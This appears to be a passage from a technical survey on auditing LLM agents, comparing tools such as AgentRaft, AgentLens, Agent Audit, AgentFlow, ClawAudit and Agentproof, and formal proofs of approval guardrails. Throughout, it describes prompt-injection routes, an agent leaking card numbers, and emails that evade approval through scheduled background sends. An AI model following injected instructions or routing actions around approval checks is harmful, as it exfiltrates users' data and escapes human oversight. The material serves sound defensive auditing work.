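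A turn limit can be sound if the auditor has a small table of states. With four states, for example, the shortest route to any state never visits one twice, so it takes at most three steps, counting the user's clicks. If a violation is possible, it can therefore occur by the fourth step, and a search that tries every choice up to that point will not miss a violation of the property in the table. This reasoning doesn't justify a limit on tests with a real model, which may need many turns of persuasion before it makes a call that a symbolic search would try at once.

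A loop bound can hide a flaw, depending on the code. Suppose a harness tries to send an email through its main mail service and, after three failures, switches to a backup that lacks the approval check. An analysis that follows the retry loop at most three times never reaches the backup. If the code gave up after three attempts, the same bound would be harmless.

Ranking can also miss violations, even though it changes only the order in which an engine explores paths. Any paths still waiting when time runs out go untested, just as if the auditor had deleted them. The loss can be estimated for KLEECopilot, the LLM-guided tool from the previous section, because Chen, Xiao and colleagues compared which violations the five best search strategies found. KLEECopilot found 87, including seven that none of the others found. Another six were found only by depth-first search, which keeps following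 the most recent branch, and nine more only by one or both of two strategies that choose at random. KLEECopilot therefore missed at least 15 violations, so its recall was at most 87 out of 102, or 85%, even against this incomplete list.

KLEECopilot missed some violations because it leaves loops and recursive code early if the LLM hasn't marked them. In the assembler NASM, for example, the LLM didn't mark the recursive code that reads command-line options from a file. Depth-first search stayed in that code and found violations there.

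The tool built by Chen, Xiao and colleagues goes back to choosing paths at random if it executes 35 million instructions without reaching new code, in case it has been heading for a mark that no input can reach. Their experiments show that code coverage is a poor measure of the loss. When they removed the LLM's guidance but kept the preference for leaving loops, average line coverage rose by 3.3%, but the number of violations fell from 87 to 61.

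### Letting an LLM choose the tool chains

An audit of an agent can also narrow the search to tools that could plausibly follow one another. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to look for data over-exposure, in which an agent passes on more data than the user asked it to. In one example, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and also sends the card number and security code.

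AgentRaft first builds a graph in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the output of the first could become input for the second. It makes three cuts:

1. It compares data types and drops pairs whose types do not match and cannot be converted.
2. It asks an LLM whether the output of the first tool makes sense as input for the second, given their descriptions, and drops the pair if not.
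3. It lists the chains from tools that return user data to tools that send data to outsiders, leaving out any chain that visits the same tool twice.

AgentRaft then generates five user requests for each remaining chain and runs the agent on them. In the four agents the team assembled from real tools, 608 chains remained, and 347 of them exposed too much data.

In an agent for office work, AgentRaft found 93 of 94 known risky chains with 150 requests. Requests that an LLM wrote without the graph found only 11 when the results were judged the same way.

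Lin and colleagues also found that the graph contained 301 of the 321 real arrows, a recall of 93.77%. The missing arrows mostly involved dependencies or data formats that the tools' descriptions did not mention. One missing arrow removes every chain that passes through it, so longer chains are more likely to be lost. If arrows went missing independently at this rate, a chain of three arrows would survive about 82% of the time.

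The choice of LLM made a larger difference. AgentRaft found 94 risky chains in the office agent when DeepSeek-V3.2 built the graph, 86 with Qwen3-Plus and 82 with GPT-4.1. An auditor using only GPT-4.1 would have had no sign that at least 12 chains were missing.

The figure of 93 out of 94 has a related limitation, because the 94 "known" chains are the ones that AgentRaft itself found in its full run on the same agent. A risky chain that the graph left out appears in neither number, so the comparison shows how quickly AgentRaft confirms the chains it can find, but not what the pruning lost.

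Whether a cut is reasonable also depends on the threat. Lin and colleagues give `read_email` followed by `read_file` as a pair that the LLM should reject, since an email's text is not normally a file path. That is sensible for accidental over-exposure, but in a prompt injection attack the email may well contain a file path and an instruction to open it. Anyone who reused the graph to look for injection would miss one of the most obvious routes. The type check has a similar weakness. It would be safe if code passed values straight from one tool to the next, but in an agent the model passes them, and it can extract a street address from a scanned letter.

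Chains that loop back to the same tool matter too, but the third cut removes them. For example, the assistant might read an index file to learn the name of a second file, then read that file and email it. The shorter chain from `read_file` to `send_email` remains, but its tests won't necessarily include a case where one file names another.

Finally, people had to label the tools that send data out. An auditor who marked only `send_email` in the office assistant would miss every chain that ends in `fetch_url`.

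### How AgentLens filters and ranks paths

AgentLens searches a graph of an agent's components for paths from an entry point, such as a user's prompt or an uploaded file, to a critical operation, such as a database query or a system command. The graph also records suspected weaknesses and guardrails. Many of the paths overlap, so Lv and colleagues first remove any path that lies wholly inside another. They then group the remaining paths by entry point, critical operation and weaknesses, and keep one from each group.

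The remaining paths receive a priority score:

priority = 0.7 × (severity ÷ highest severity) − 0.3 × (length ÷ greatest length)

A path's severity is the sum of its weaknesses' scores, so three minor weaknesses can count as much as one serious one. The highest severity and greatest length are those among the paths that survived the filter. Length counts against a path because an attack through more components has to satisfy more conditions.

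Suppose two paths remain. Path A has severity 9 and length 6, and path B has severity 6 and length 3.

- With the published weights, A scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.40, and B scores 0.7 × 6/9 − 0.3 × 3/6 ≈ 0.32. A goes first.
- With equal weights of 0.5, A scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and B scores 0.5 × 6/9 − 0.5 × 3/6 ≈ 0.08. B goes first.

The order changes when the weight on severity drops below 0.6, which is not far from the 0.7 that Lv and colleagues chose empirically. It can also change while the weights stay the same. If the search finds a third path with severity 18 and length 6, the highest severity doubles. A's score then falls to 0.05 and B's to about 0.08, so B comes before A although neither path has changed. An auditor with time for only two tests would test the new path and B, and skip A.

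Lv and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by testing every path that survived the filter, so no paths were lost because of the ranking. Paths can still be lost to the filter, which removes them before the ranking begins.

Two routes to `send_email` in the office assistant start from the supplier's web page and end at the same mail function, where a scanner found that nothing checks the recipient's address. On the first route, the harness shows the approval window before sending. On the second, the model schedules the message for later, and a background job sends it without approval. Because the routes share an entry point, a critical operation and a weakness, AgentLens's rule puts them in one group and keeps only one. If it keeps the first, the user declines at the approval window during the test, and the audit records no flaw because the second route is never tested.

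The rule would keep both routes if an earlier step had marked the missing approval as a weakness, because their weaknesses would then differ. It fails only for flaws that nobody has suspected yet, but finding those is a large part of an audit's purpose. A simple fix would be to also group paths by the guardrails they pass through, which the graph already records.

Removing contained paths carries a similar risk. Suppose outside text can enter through a web page that the assistant saves as a file, or through a file that someone uploads. The path from the file to `send_email` lies inside the longer path from the page through the file to `send_email`, so the filter drops the shorter one. If the test of the longer path succeeds, little is lost. But if the harness strips hostile text from web pages before saving them, that test fails, even though an attack through an uploaded file would have worked.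 The filter keeps the longer path, which the priority formula treats as harder to exploit.

Both cases are inferences from the published rules, and Lv and colleagues report no flaw that their filter hid. AgentLens missed five of 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, but that total does not show how many were missed because the filter removed the path and how many because the attack failed for another reason.

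### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can judge a clean result only by knowing what the auditor left out. An audit report should therefore give:

- the exact property, the facts the auditor tracked to check it, and the assumptions that make each reduction sound
- the entry points and sinks, and how the auditor chose them
- every limit on turns, loop iterations, input sizes and running time, and whether the search reached it
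- the number of paths before and after each filter, and the rule that the filter applied
- the ranking formula and its weights, if some paths went untested
- any LLM that chose or ranked paths, with its version and the variation between runs or models.

These details let readers ask about what was not tested. Readers who see only "No unapproved email found" may trust the whole product, but if they also see "We grouped 40 routes to the mail function into nine and tested one from each," they can ask whether the other 31 all pass through the approval window.

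The auditor can also estimate the loss by testing a random sample of the discarded paths. If 60 such tests find no flaw, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the discarded paths have a flaw that these tests would reveal. Out of 600 discarded paths, almost 30 could still have such a flaw. The auditor should sample each filter's discards separately, because a pooled sample could consist mostly of harmless duplicates and miss the few paths that a riskier filter removed. A flaw in any sampled path is a reason to change the filter that discarded the path and run the search again.

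## Evidence from reading source code and configuration

Reading the source code and configuration is usually the way to find paths to test that takes the least effort. It needs no model, test accounts or running servers, and a program can do most of the reading. Semgrep, CodeQL and other general-purpose scanners work well on ordinary software, but they miss many paths through an agent because a framework, rather than a line of code, connects the parts.

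### Connections that are not function calls

Suppose the company splits the office assistant into two agents: a reader, which gathers information, and a mailer, which sends it. In a typical agent framework, the program would look roughly like this:

```python
session = Session("office.db")

@tool
def fetch_url(url): ...

@tool
def read_file(path): ...

send_email = RemoteTool("mail-server", require_approval="always")

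mailer = Agent(prompt="Send mail for the user.",
               tools=[send_email])
reader = Agent(prompt="Find what the user needs.",
               tools=[fetch_url, read_file],
               handoffs=[mailer])

run(reader, user_request, session=session)
```

A conventional scanner builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and follows data along it. No line of this program calls any of the three tools, so the map has no route to them. The framework makes the connections when the program runs:

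- The decorator `@tool` offers the function below it to models as a tool.
- The `tools` lists determine which agent can call which tool.
- The `handoffs` list lets the reader pass the task to the mailer, along with whatever the reader has found.
- The shared `session` stores the conversation, so text that one agent saves can reach the other later.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar program to explain the problem. A scanner that does not model the framework treats all of these as ordinary arguments and lists. It reads even the guardrail, `require_approval="always"`, as plain text. It can still report an `eval` inside a tool, because that flaw is visible within one function, but it cannot connect the supplier's web page with an outgoing email.

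When several people use the same agent, shared sessions also risk exposing one person's data to another. *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps* (Sen and Liu, 2026) proposes a taint analysis that looks for places where different users' data overlap. The paper lists the model itself, which the analysis has to treat as a black box, as one of the unsolved problems.

### How Agent Audit scores a suspected flaw

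Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues from the first section, mostly avoids tracing these connections. It treats a function's parameters as hostile from the start, so it doesn't need to know how the data got there. The analysis has four steps:

1. Mark the sources, which include function parameters, text returned by a model and data from web requests.
2. Record which values in the function feed into which others.
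3. Look for sanitisers, which are operations that should make data safe, such as quoting text before it goes into a command line.
4. Search outwards from the tainted values for a sink.

Agent Audit then gives each finding a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 inside a function that the framework offers as a tool, because a tool's input probably comes from a model, and at 0.55 elsewhere. A sanitiser multiplies the score by 0.20, and more than twenty other adjustments can raise or lower it. A score of at least 0.92 puts a finding in the top tier ("block"), at least 0.60 makes it a warning, and at least 0.30 makes it information. Agent Audit suppresses findings with lower scores.

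These numbers can hide a serious flaw. Take the `eval` calculator from the first section, with a type check added:

```python
@tool
def calculate(expression):
    if not isinstance(expression, str):
        return "refused"
    return eval(expression)
```

Agent Audit counts the `isinstance` call as a sanitiser, even though the call only confirms that the input is text, and an attacker's code is also text. If no other adjustment applies, the score is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the finding is left out of the report. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment, not from a formal model, so an auditor should at least read the suppressed findings for tools that can run code.

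Under these tiers, a finding in ordinary harness code starts at 0.55, so without other adjustments it counts only as information, and a team that acts only on warnings will miss it. Taint steps cannot find the approval flaw in `dispatch` at any threshold, because the recipient is supposed to come from the model.

### Checking MCP configuration

An agent's configuration can be dangerous even if all its code is correct. Suppose the office assistant gets `read_file` from an MCP server, with these settings:

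```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "quick-file-server", "/"],
      "env": {"MAIL_PASSWORD": "tulip-4471"}
    }
  }
}
```

The slash gives the server access to the whole disk instead of only the workspace. The command downloads a package from a public registry and runs it without pinning a version, so whoever controls the package can change what runs on the company's machine. The mail password is passed to a program that only needs to read files, and anyone who can open the configuration can also read the password.

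Agent Audit parses nine configuration formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor. It has rules for broad file access, unverified server sources, secrets in environment variables, missing sandboxes or authentication, weak argument schemas and too many servers. According to Zhang and colleagues, Semgrep and Bandit treat configuration files as opaque data.

A configuration file names a server but doesn't contain the tool descriptions the server will send to the model. Agent Audit therefore has a separate command that connects to a running server and lists its tools without executing any. It searches the descriptions for hostile instructions and for web addresses that could receive stolen data. To detect shadowing, it counts the single-character edits between tool names on different servers. A server can also change its tools after an audit, so another rule compares the current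 setup with a saved baseline.

Checking a configuration file can show what it permits, but that file may not be the one in use. A developer's laptop may have its own copy, and an administrator may have confined the whole server to one folder by other means. An auditor should therefore collect the configuration from the machine where the agent runs.

### What the 42 flaws measure

As the first section reported, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 flaws and raised six false alarms. Ten of the 42 flaws were in MCP configurations and twelve were exposed credentials, so more than half of the test measures pattern matching in settings and secrets, not the tracing of data. All six false alarms came from the configuration rules. Zhang and colleagues report that the scanner found every configuration flaw, so about 10 of its 16 configuration reports were real (63%).

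The scanner's two misses were both in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown, which were outside its main scope. One was a credential in a Markdown file. The other was a background process, and the team had not yet implemented the rule for detecting it.

The scanner's developers chose the 22 samples, so the 42 flaws are not a random draw from real projects, although some samples reproduce published flaws in LangChain and others copy patterns from production code. Even for a random draw, finding 40 of 42 flaws would be compatible with a true recall of about 84% to 99%. The set is also a weak test of how many flaws Agent Audit misses by following data only within single functions. It found all 19 injection and code-execution flaws, so none of them required following data between functions, but flaws in a larger program might.

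### AgentFlow's dependency graph

Wang and colleagues reconstruct the connections that Agent Audit skips. Their tool, AgentFlow, first recognises framework constructs such as decorators, agent definitions and handoffs. It then traces each name back to its definition. When `send_email` appears in the mailer's tool list, for example, AgentFlow finds the line that created it and the approval setting on that line. From these facts it draws a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and guardrails. Three kinds of edges join them:

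| Edge | What it records | Examples in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Component | which parts belong together | reader – `fetch_url`; mailer – `send_email`; approval – `send_email`; reader – mailer |
| Control | where execution may go next | reader → `fetch_url`; reader → `read_file`; reader → mailer; mailer → approval → `send_email` |
| Data | where information may travel | prompt → reader; `fetch_url` → reader; reader → mailer; reader → session → mailer; mailer → `send_email` |

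The graph includes every transfer that the program permits, following the pessimistic assumption from the section on path explosion. The analysis is still unsound, because AgentFlow leaves out constructs it doesn't recognise. It covers 143 constructs in five Python frameworks, and would probably recognise little in a harness with a custom dispatcher like `dispatch`.

In a test on 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project, whereas the earlier tools Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar recovered at most four nodes and two edges. A larger graph is more useful only if it is correct, which these counts do not measure.

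The component edges also yield an agent bill of materials, which lists the parts each agent uses. If a mail server turns out to be malicious, a company can look up which agents depend on it. On 100 projects, AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. The scanner from the company Trusera listed 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no links.

The published query for the bill lists prompts, models, tools, memory and other agents, but not guardrails, so it would not show that `send_email` needs approval. Component edges also have no direction, so following them from the mailer leads through the reader to `fetch_url`, which the mailer cannot call. To determine what an agent can do, an auditor also needs the control edges.

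### From a prompt to a dangerous tool

AgentFlow's security query looks for a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that meet three conditions:

1. Data edges lead from p to a, possibly through other agents or memory.
2. Control edges lead from a to c.
3. A data edge carries arguments directly from a to c.

Suppose the auditor takes the reader's prompt as the only source and marks all three tools as sensitive. The query returns three results:

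- the reader's prompt, the reader and `fetch_url`
- the reader's prompt, the reader and `read_file`
- the reader's prompt, the mailer and `send_email`.

A scanner limited to function calls would miss the last result, because information from the reader's prompt reaches the mailer only in the handoff, through the reader's message or the shared session.

The published query would return the same three results if a developer removed the approval requirement from `send_email`. With approval, the control edges run from the mailer through the approval step to the tool, and that still counts as a route. The graph records the guardrail, so an auditor can check each route for one, but the list of results alone does not show which tools have one.

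The results also don't show who could exploit the route, because the reader's prompt might be fixed text that only the developer can change. An outsider does control the supplier's page, which enters through the data that `fetch_url` returns to the reader. Both sources lead to the same tools in this small program, but they may not in a larger one, so an auditor looking for prompt injection should also start the search from tools that return outside text.

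### What the figures from 5,399 projects show

Wang and colleagues ran the query on 5,399 GitHub projects. AgentFlow flagged 238 of them (4.4%), producing 4,357 separate reports. In 129 projects the tool at the end of the route could send data out, and in 41 it could run commands or code. The median analysis took 14 seconds, so scanning on this scale is practical.

Two team members then read the source code behind 100 sampled reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. Of the other 27, 25 contained a real route to a tool that the reviewers judged harmless. In 13 of these, the tool handled local files without writing or deleting anything; in seven, it ran read-only database queries; and in five, it was a restricted calculator. So about 98 of the 100 reports described a real route, and most of the errors were about whether the tool it reached was harmful.

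Some of those 25 could be real flaws in another agent. A tool that only reads local files is harmless if nothing it reads can leave the machine, but in the office assistant `fetch_url` can send out whatever `read_file` returns. If all 13 file cases counted as real flaws, precision would be 86% instead of 73%.

To look for missed flaws, the reviewers also read 100 agents that had privileged tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found a risk in nine of them. Many of the misses came from custom wrappers around commands and from tools that the program attached while running. Nine in 100 is the share of unflagged agents that have a flaw, so it does not mean that recall, the share of flawed agents that the tool flags, is about 91%.

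Computing recall would also require the number of unflagged agents with privileged tools. If AgentFlow had correctly flagged 300 agents and another 1,000 had privileged tools but no report, a 9% miss rate would mean 90 missed agents and a recall of 300/390, or 77%. With 10,000 such unflagged agents, 900 would be missed and recall would be 25%. The published figures also use different units, since the 73% refers to reports and the 9% to agents, and one project can produce dozens of reports. Neither sample includes agents whose dangerous tool nobody recognised as privileged.

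### What a tool's own code can do

A tool's description is a poor guide to whether the tool is sensitive. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) determine this from the tool's code. Their static analysis follows the code to every library function that interacts with the outside world, for example by writing a file or opening a network connection. It then produces a synopsis, a short list of which inputs can influence which effects.

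A test of this approach used a real MCP server for software developers, with a hidden flaw added for the test. The server's `write_file` tool is supposed to write content to a path. The altered version also sends the tool's name and the length of the content to an outside server that collects usage statistics. The synopsis has three entries: the path influences a file write, the content influences a file write, and the content influences a network write. The last entry reveals the undisclosed transmission.

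A synopsis for the office assistant's `fetch_url` would show that the address affects network traffic, so an auditor who labelled sinks from synopses would not miss this sink.

A synopsis does not show which file a tool will write, because the path is supplied only when the tool is called. If the company's rule allows writing only inside the workspace, static analysis alone has to reject every call to `write_file`. Adam and colleagues therefore ask tool developers to replace each risky library function with a sandboxed version that checks the actual path or address against a policy sent with the call. A second analysis confirms that no unprotected effect remains and that nothing in the tool's code can alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

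The comparison covered three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful version. Static analysis alone made the right decision in five of the six cases but blocked a legitimate file write. A single sandbox around the whole server, with a fixed policy, was right in three cases, and the combination was right in all six. These results demonstrate the approach but don't measure its accuracy, because the team built the cases and supplied the policies.

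The prototype works on tools written in Rust, whose strict type system makes effects easier to identify. Adam and colleagues expect the analysis of Python and JavaScript to be less reliable or to reject more harmless calls. The analysis cannot cover shell commands, databases or web services, whatever language the tool is written in. If the tool runs on another firm's server, the customer also needs technical proof that the server is running the analysed code.

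### Rules for a finished product

AgentFlow analyses programs built on frameworks, not finished products like OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can use the shell, files, browser and stored passwords of whoever starts it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits OpenClaw's source code and presents ClawAudit, a set of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries. One rule flags code that puts the name of the user's working folder into the system prompt, because a folder name can contain line breaks and instructions.

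To test the rules, the team collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw and recovered the code from just before each fix. They wrote the rules using the 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested them once on the 217 that followed. This is a stronger test than using the flaws that inspired the rules.

| Scanner | Recall with standard rules | Recall with ClawAudit added |
|---|---|---|
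| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

ClawAudit's recall on the later advisories was within four percentage points of its recall on the earlier ones, so its rules generalised beyond the earlier ones. The improvement over Semgrep's standard rules was largest for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The standard rules detected none of the 15 advisories about symbolic links, and ClawAudit's detected 13.

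However, the scoring was generous. A scanner got credit for an advisory if it reported anything in any file that the fix had changed, even a different problem on a different line. A rule that fires often will therefore score well by accident. Running the same rules on the repaired files would help to separate real detections from accidental matches, because a report that remains after the fix probably did not concern the flaw.

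On the current version of OpenClaw, ClawAudit produced 3,473 reports with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. One reviewer examined 25 from each tool and judged three of each 25 to be real, a precision of 12%. A report counted as real if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, whether or not anyone could exploit it. The six real reports came from six narrow rules, and none came from the rules that fired most often. The sample was deliberately chosen to cover different rules, so 12% of the 7,229 reports is not a valid estimate of the number of real flaws in OpenClaw.

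One published CodeQL query can both raise false alarms and miss real flaws. It flags code that joins pieces of a file path if a variable has a suspicious name, such as `userInput` or `filename`, and the surrounding function contains no containment check. This can cause a false alarm when a variable called `filename` holds a trusted setting, or when the containment check is in a separate helper function. The query misses some flaws because it accepts any call to `startsWith` as a containment check. It would pass a JavaScript version of the office assistant's `read_file`, whose flaw is that it relies on `startsWith`. ClawAudit also has a Semgrep rule for paths guarded only by `startsWith`, and that rule produced one of the six real reports.

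Some flaws don't match any recognisable code pattern. Suppose `fetch_url` refuses addresses on a list of internal machines, but the list is missing a machine. The code looks correct, and only someone who knows the company's network can find the gap. Even under the generous scoring, ClawAudit's recall for incomplete lists of this kind was 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL.

Of 104 standard CodeQL queries, 21 did not finish within four hours each on OpenClaw's 16,433 files, including the queries for command injection and server-side request forgery. An audit report that lists no command injection should therefore state whether the query for it finished.

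### Using a language model to sort the reports

When seven of every eight reports are false, people spend most of their time rejecting them. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM for part of that work. The tool traces model-generated text towards sensitive operations in applications that use LLMs. The released code is set up so that a DeepSeek model then helps verify the taint analysis findings.

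Developers confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities that TaintP2X found when run on 75 open-source repositories, and had fixed five of them. A developer's confirmation is stronger evidence than a researcher's own judgement, because the developer knows how people use the software and has some reason to dispute the report. Seven is only a minimum, though, because a developer who never replies has neither confirmed nor rejected the report.

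An LLM that rejects reports may reject real flaws, so the auditor should check a sample of its rejections, as with any other heuristic filter.

### From a route to a vulnerability

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes finding a dangerous operation from finding a vulnerability. It compares three tools that use the same operation to run system commands. The first runs whatever command the agent supplies. The second replaces the agent's input with a fixed command. The third checks the agent's command against a list of permitted ones. A scanner that looks only for the operation reports all three alike.

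Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, works backwards from each sensitive operation. It builds a small graph showing where the operation's input may come from, what might guard the operation and what outside effect it could have. The tool found 23,866 such operations in 67 repositories, and the whole run took 51 minutes on a laptop. It recovered a possible route from an input for 41% of the operations and a possible guard for 13%.

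These percentages measure what the analysis could detect, not how safe the repositories are. For example, it recovered an input for 84% of file writes but only 2% of browser actions. AgentSecGraph works mainly within local code, so it can miss a guard in another module. It produced a graph for every operation, but this means only that it wrote one file for each, whether or not the file was correct.

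Cui then tried to reproduce selected behaviours under controlled conditions and succeeded with 22, in 13 repositories. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was still awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions, because of protections or the intended use of the software. Cui chose the cases, so the proportion of vulnerabilities among them is not an estimate for all 23,866 operations.

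Separately, Cui found that AgentSecGraph's graphs retained 91.1% of the known facts about nine cases, such as their sources and guards. This figure does not measure accuracy. A list of operations alone retained 20%. The graphs retained all five guards in those cases, but this does not show that any of the guards was sufficient.

An auditor can establish from source code and configuration that a code path exists, and sometimes that it bypasses a guardrail, but only a test can show that a running agent takes that path.

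An auditor also can't always tell from reading the code whether a guardrail works. The gap in the approval check is visible in the code of `dispatch`, but the two-agent version contains only the setting `require_approval="always"`, which the framework has to enforce. The auditor can read the framework's code too, but the installed version may differ from the one in the repository, and the approval window may cut off a long message. The code has no guardrail for `fetch_url`, but the company's firewall might still block requests to unknown sites, which scanning the assistant's repository would not reveal.

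## Proving properties of the harness

A proof can establish that a guardrail works for every tool call, including calls no tester would think to try. It doesn't require predicting the model's behavior, because the auditor assumes the model may emit any call and works out what the code would do with it, as in the symbolic run of `dispatch`. This approach suits four kinds of property: the agent loop ends, a run stays within its budget, certain actions wait for approval, and a tool uses only its declared capabilities.

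Each proof assumes complete interception, meaning that every tool call passes through the code the proof describes. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the model as an adversary and assumes only that the harness can intercept each call before it reaches the host's files, network or other interfaces. The office assistant would violate this assumption if a background job could contact the mail server directly, or if a tool's own script opened a network connection. A check attached to the model's replies would also miss any call the harness dispatches without a model turn. An auditor can look for these gaps by listing every function that touches the network, disk or mail server and confirming that only the guarded dispatcher calls it.

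### Guarantees up to k steps

Bounded model checking takes a property and a number k, and searches for a violation within k steps. A solver looks for a starting state, k tool calls and the resulting states that make this formula true:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, c₁, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, cₖ, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Start is true of the permitted starting states, and Step(s, c, s′) is true if call c can take the environment from s to s′. Bad is true of states that break the rule, such as one where an unapproved email has been sent.

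If the solver finds such values, the calls among them form a counterexample that the auditor can replay. If no such values exist, no run of up to k steps breaks the rule. If the solver runs out of time or memory, the result is inconclusive. A single formula covers every path of up to k steps, so nobody has to list them, but path explosion can still make the formula too hard to solve.

If k is too small, the solver can miss a flaw, just as a loop bound of three hid the unguarded backup mail service. A bounded result becomes a full proof only if the auditor can show that longer runs add nothing new, which was possible with the table of four states.

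### LLMs propose and solvers check

Applying this method to a large program takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to write a contract for each function, stating what it requires from its callers and what it guarantees in return. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this work to LLMs, under the principle "agents propose, solvers verify". Its system, BMC-Agent, checks functions one at a time and can replace the functions they call with stand-ins that obey the replaced functions' contracts.

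One example is a function that reads four bytes from memory. The LLM first proposes that the address must not be null. The solver finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes. No caller in the program supplies such an address, so the LLM proposes a stricter contract that requires four readable bytes. The solver proves the function safe under this contract, which every caller must then meet.

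An LLM could hide any flaw by tightening contracts until no allowed input triggers it. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a stricter contract only if a solver check shows that the known callers already satisfy it. A function that looks safe within the program can still fail when another program calls it, because that program may not satisfy the contract.

BMC-Agent also tests each counterexample before reporting it. It replaces the stand-ins with the real functions, checks whether callers could supply the inputs, and tries to trigger the fault in a compiled program. An LLM then judges whether the situation could arise in the deployed system. If the solver reports success without checking any conditions, BMC-Agent records the result as inconclusive.

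CBMC, a software checker, was tested on 29 Linux driver programs that each contained a reachable error. It found 10 of the errors by itself and 18 when BMC-Agent directed it, with the other 11 directed runs inconclusive. On VibeOS, a small operating system written largely with LLM help, BMC-Agent reported 43 candidate bugs, and manual review confirmed 21. FM-Agent, which relies on an LLM's reasoning instead of a solver, reported 120, and 20 were real. Six of FM-Agent's confirmed bugs involved broken interface rules or steps in the wrong order, while BMC-Agent found none of this kind in VibeOS. An approval rule is a rule about the order of steps, so a low rate of false alarms on memory errors is weak evidence of how well BMC-Agent would check one.

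Sun and colleagues also submitted 42 fixes to Linux, and maintainers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. Most correct code that runs after a failure, such as a driver that switches off its clock even though the device did not suspend. The team manually confirmed another 68 defects in eleven other projects, including two in the JSON processor jq for which the maintainers published security advisories. The merged fixes and the advisories are the strongest evidence because outsiders judged them. All of this software is written in C, C++ or Rust, and none of it is an agent harness.

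### Approval on every route through a workflow

Some frameworks have developers lay out an agent as a graph, whose nodes are model calls, tools, branching points and human reviews. The model can choose only among the edges, so an auditor can check every route without predicting its choices. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that extracts such graphs from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. It makes six checks:

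- The agent can reach every exit.
- The agent can get to an exit from every step it can reach.
- No step other than an exit is a dead end.
- Every edge out of a branching point has a condition.
- The graph contains a human review.
- Every tool step declares its tools.

When a check fails, Agentproof can return a route that shows the defect. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails still go out, but normal-priority ones silently stop at the draft.

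The standard human-review check is weak because one review anywhere in the graph satisfies it. An optional check deletes all the review steps and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. The office assistant passes the standard check, but the optional one finds the unapproved route for scheduled emails, as long as the extracted graph includes the background job that sends them.

Even the optional check can miss an unapproved email. Suppose the agent, after sending an approved message, can draft a follow-up and return directly to `send_email`. The check passes because deleting the review step cuts the only route to the first email, but the agent can still send the second without approval. Agentproof can catch this with a rule about the order of steps, which it turns into a small state machine. It searches every reachable combination of a graph node and a machine state. A graph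 with 20 nodes and a machine with four states give at most 80 combinations, however long the agent runs.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had built. Five had structural defects, and ten violated a policy requiring human review. The results show that the tool can detect these problems, but they don't measure how common the problems are in practice.

The guarantee holds only if the extracted graph contains exactly the steps and transitions that the framework will execute and does not change during a run. For LangGraph, the extractor identifies human reviews partly by name, so it might accept a step called `human_review` that approves everything automatically. Agentproof also does not look inside steps, so it would miss the single-recipient flaw in `dispatch`. And if one model step can call every tool in any order, the graph has little structure to check. In a review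 by Dantas and colleagues, most of the 15 studies that check agents before execution also need a finite graph fixed in advance.

### Keeping a skill to its declared capabilities

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Its manifest lists the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or opening network connections. The property to be proved is that every capability that appears in a session's record is also in the manifest. Metere calls this capability containment. The proof has three parts and a theorem that combines them.

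| Part | Guarantee | Assumption | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of scripts | scripts have only declared effects | the analysis misses no possible effect | calls that the model makes |
| Typed dispatcher | no undeclared call reaches the host, whatever the model emits | the type checker is sound and no route bypasses the dispatcher | effects inside scripts |
| Bounded search | no session of up to K calls changes anything without a matching approved entry in the log | the formula describes the harness correctly | longer sessions |
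| Combination | containment in every session | all three parts succeed, and the harness compares the log with actual changes as it runs | leaks in ordinary messages, changes between approval and execution, and users pressured into approving |

The combined theorem is slightly too strong. Metere's definition counts every capability the model requests, even if the harness refuses the call. A model can always request an undeclared capability, and that request alone violates the definition. The argument does support the weaker claim an auditor needs, that no undeclared capability takes effect.

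The theorems also assume that the script analysis misses no effect, which the released software does not guarantee. It searches scripts for known patterns and treats `eval` and similar constructs as capable of anything, but a script might still reach the network through a library for which the scanner has no pattern.

The bounded search has a scaling problem. Metere sets K to the longest stretch between the harness's own log checks, typically about 100 calls, and expects the solver Z3 to handle searches of this size in seconds. The released version instead tries every sequence. With ten capabilities and one symbol for anything undeclared, eight calls give 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences, which Metere regards as practical, but 100 calls give about 10¹⁰⁴.

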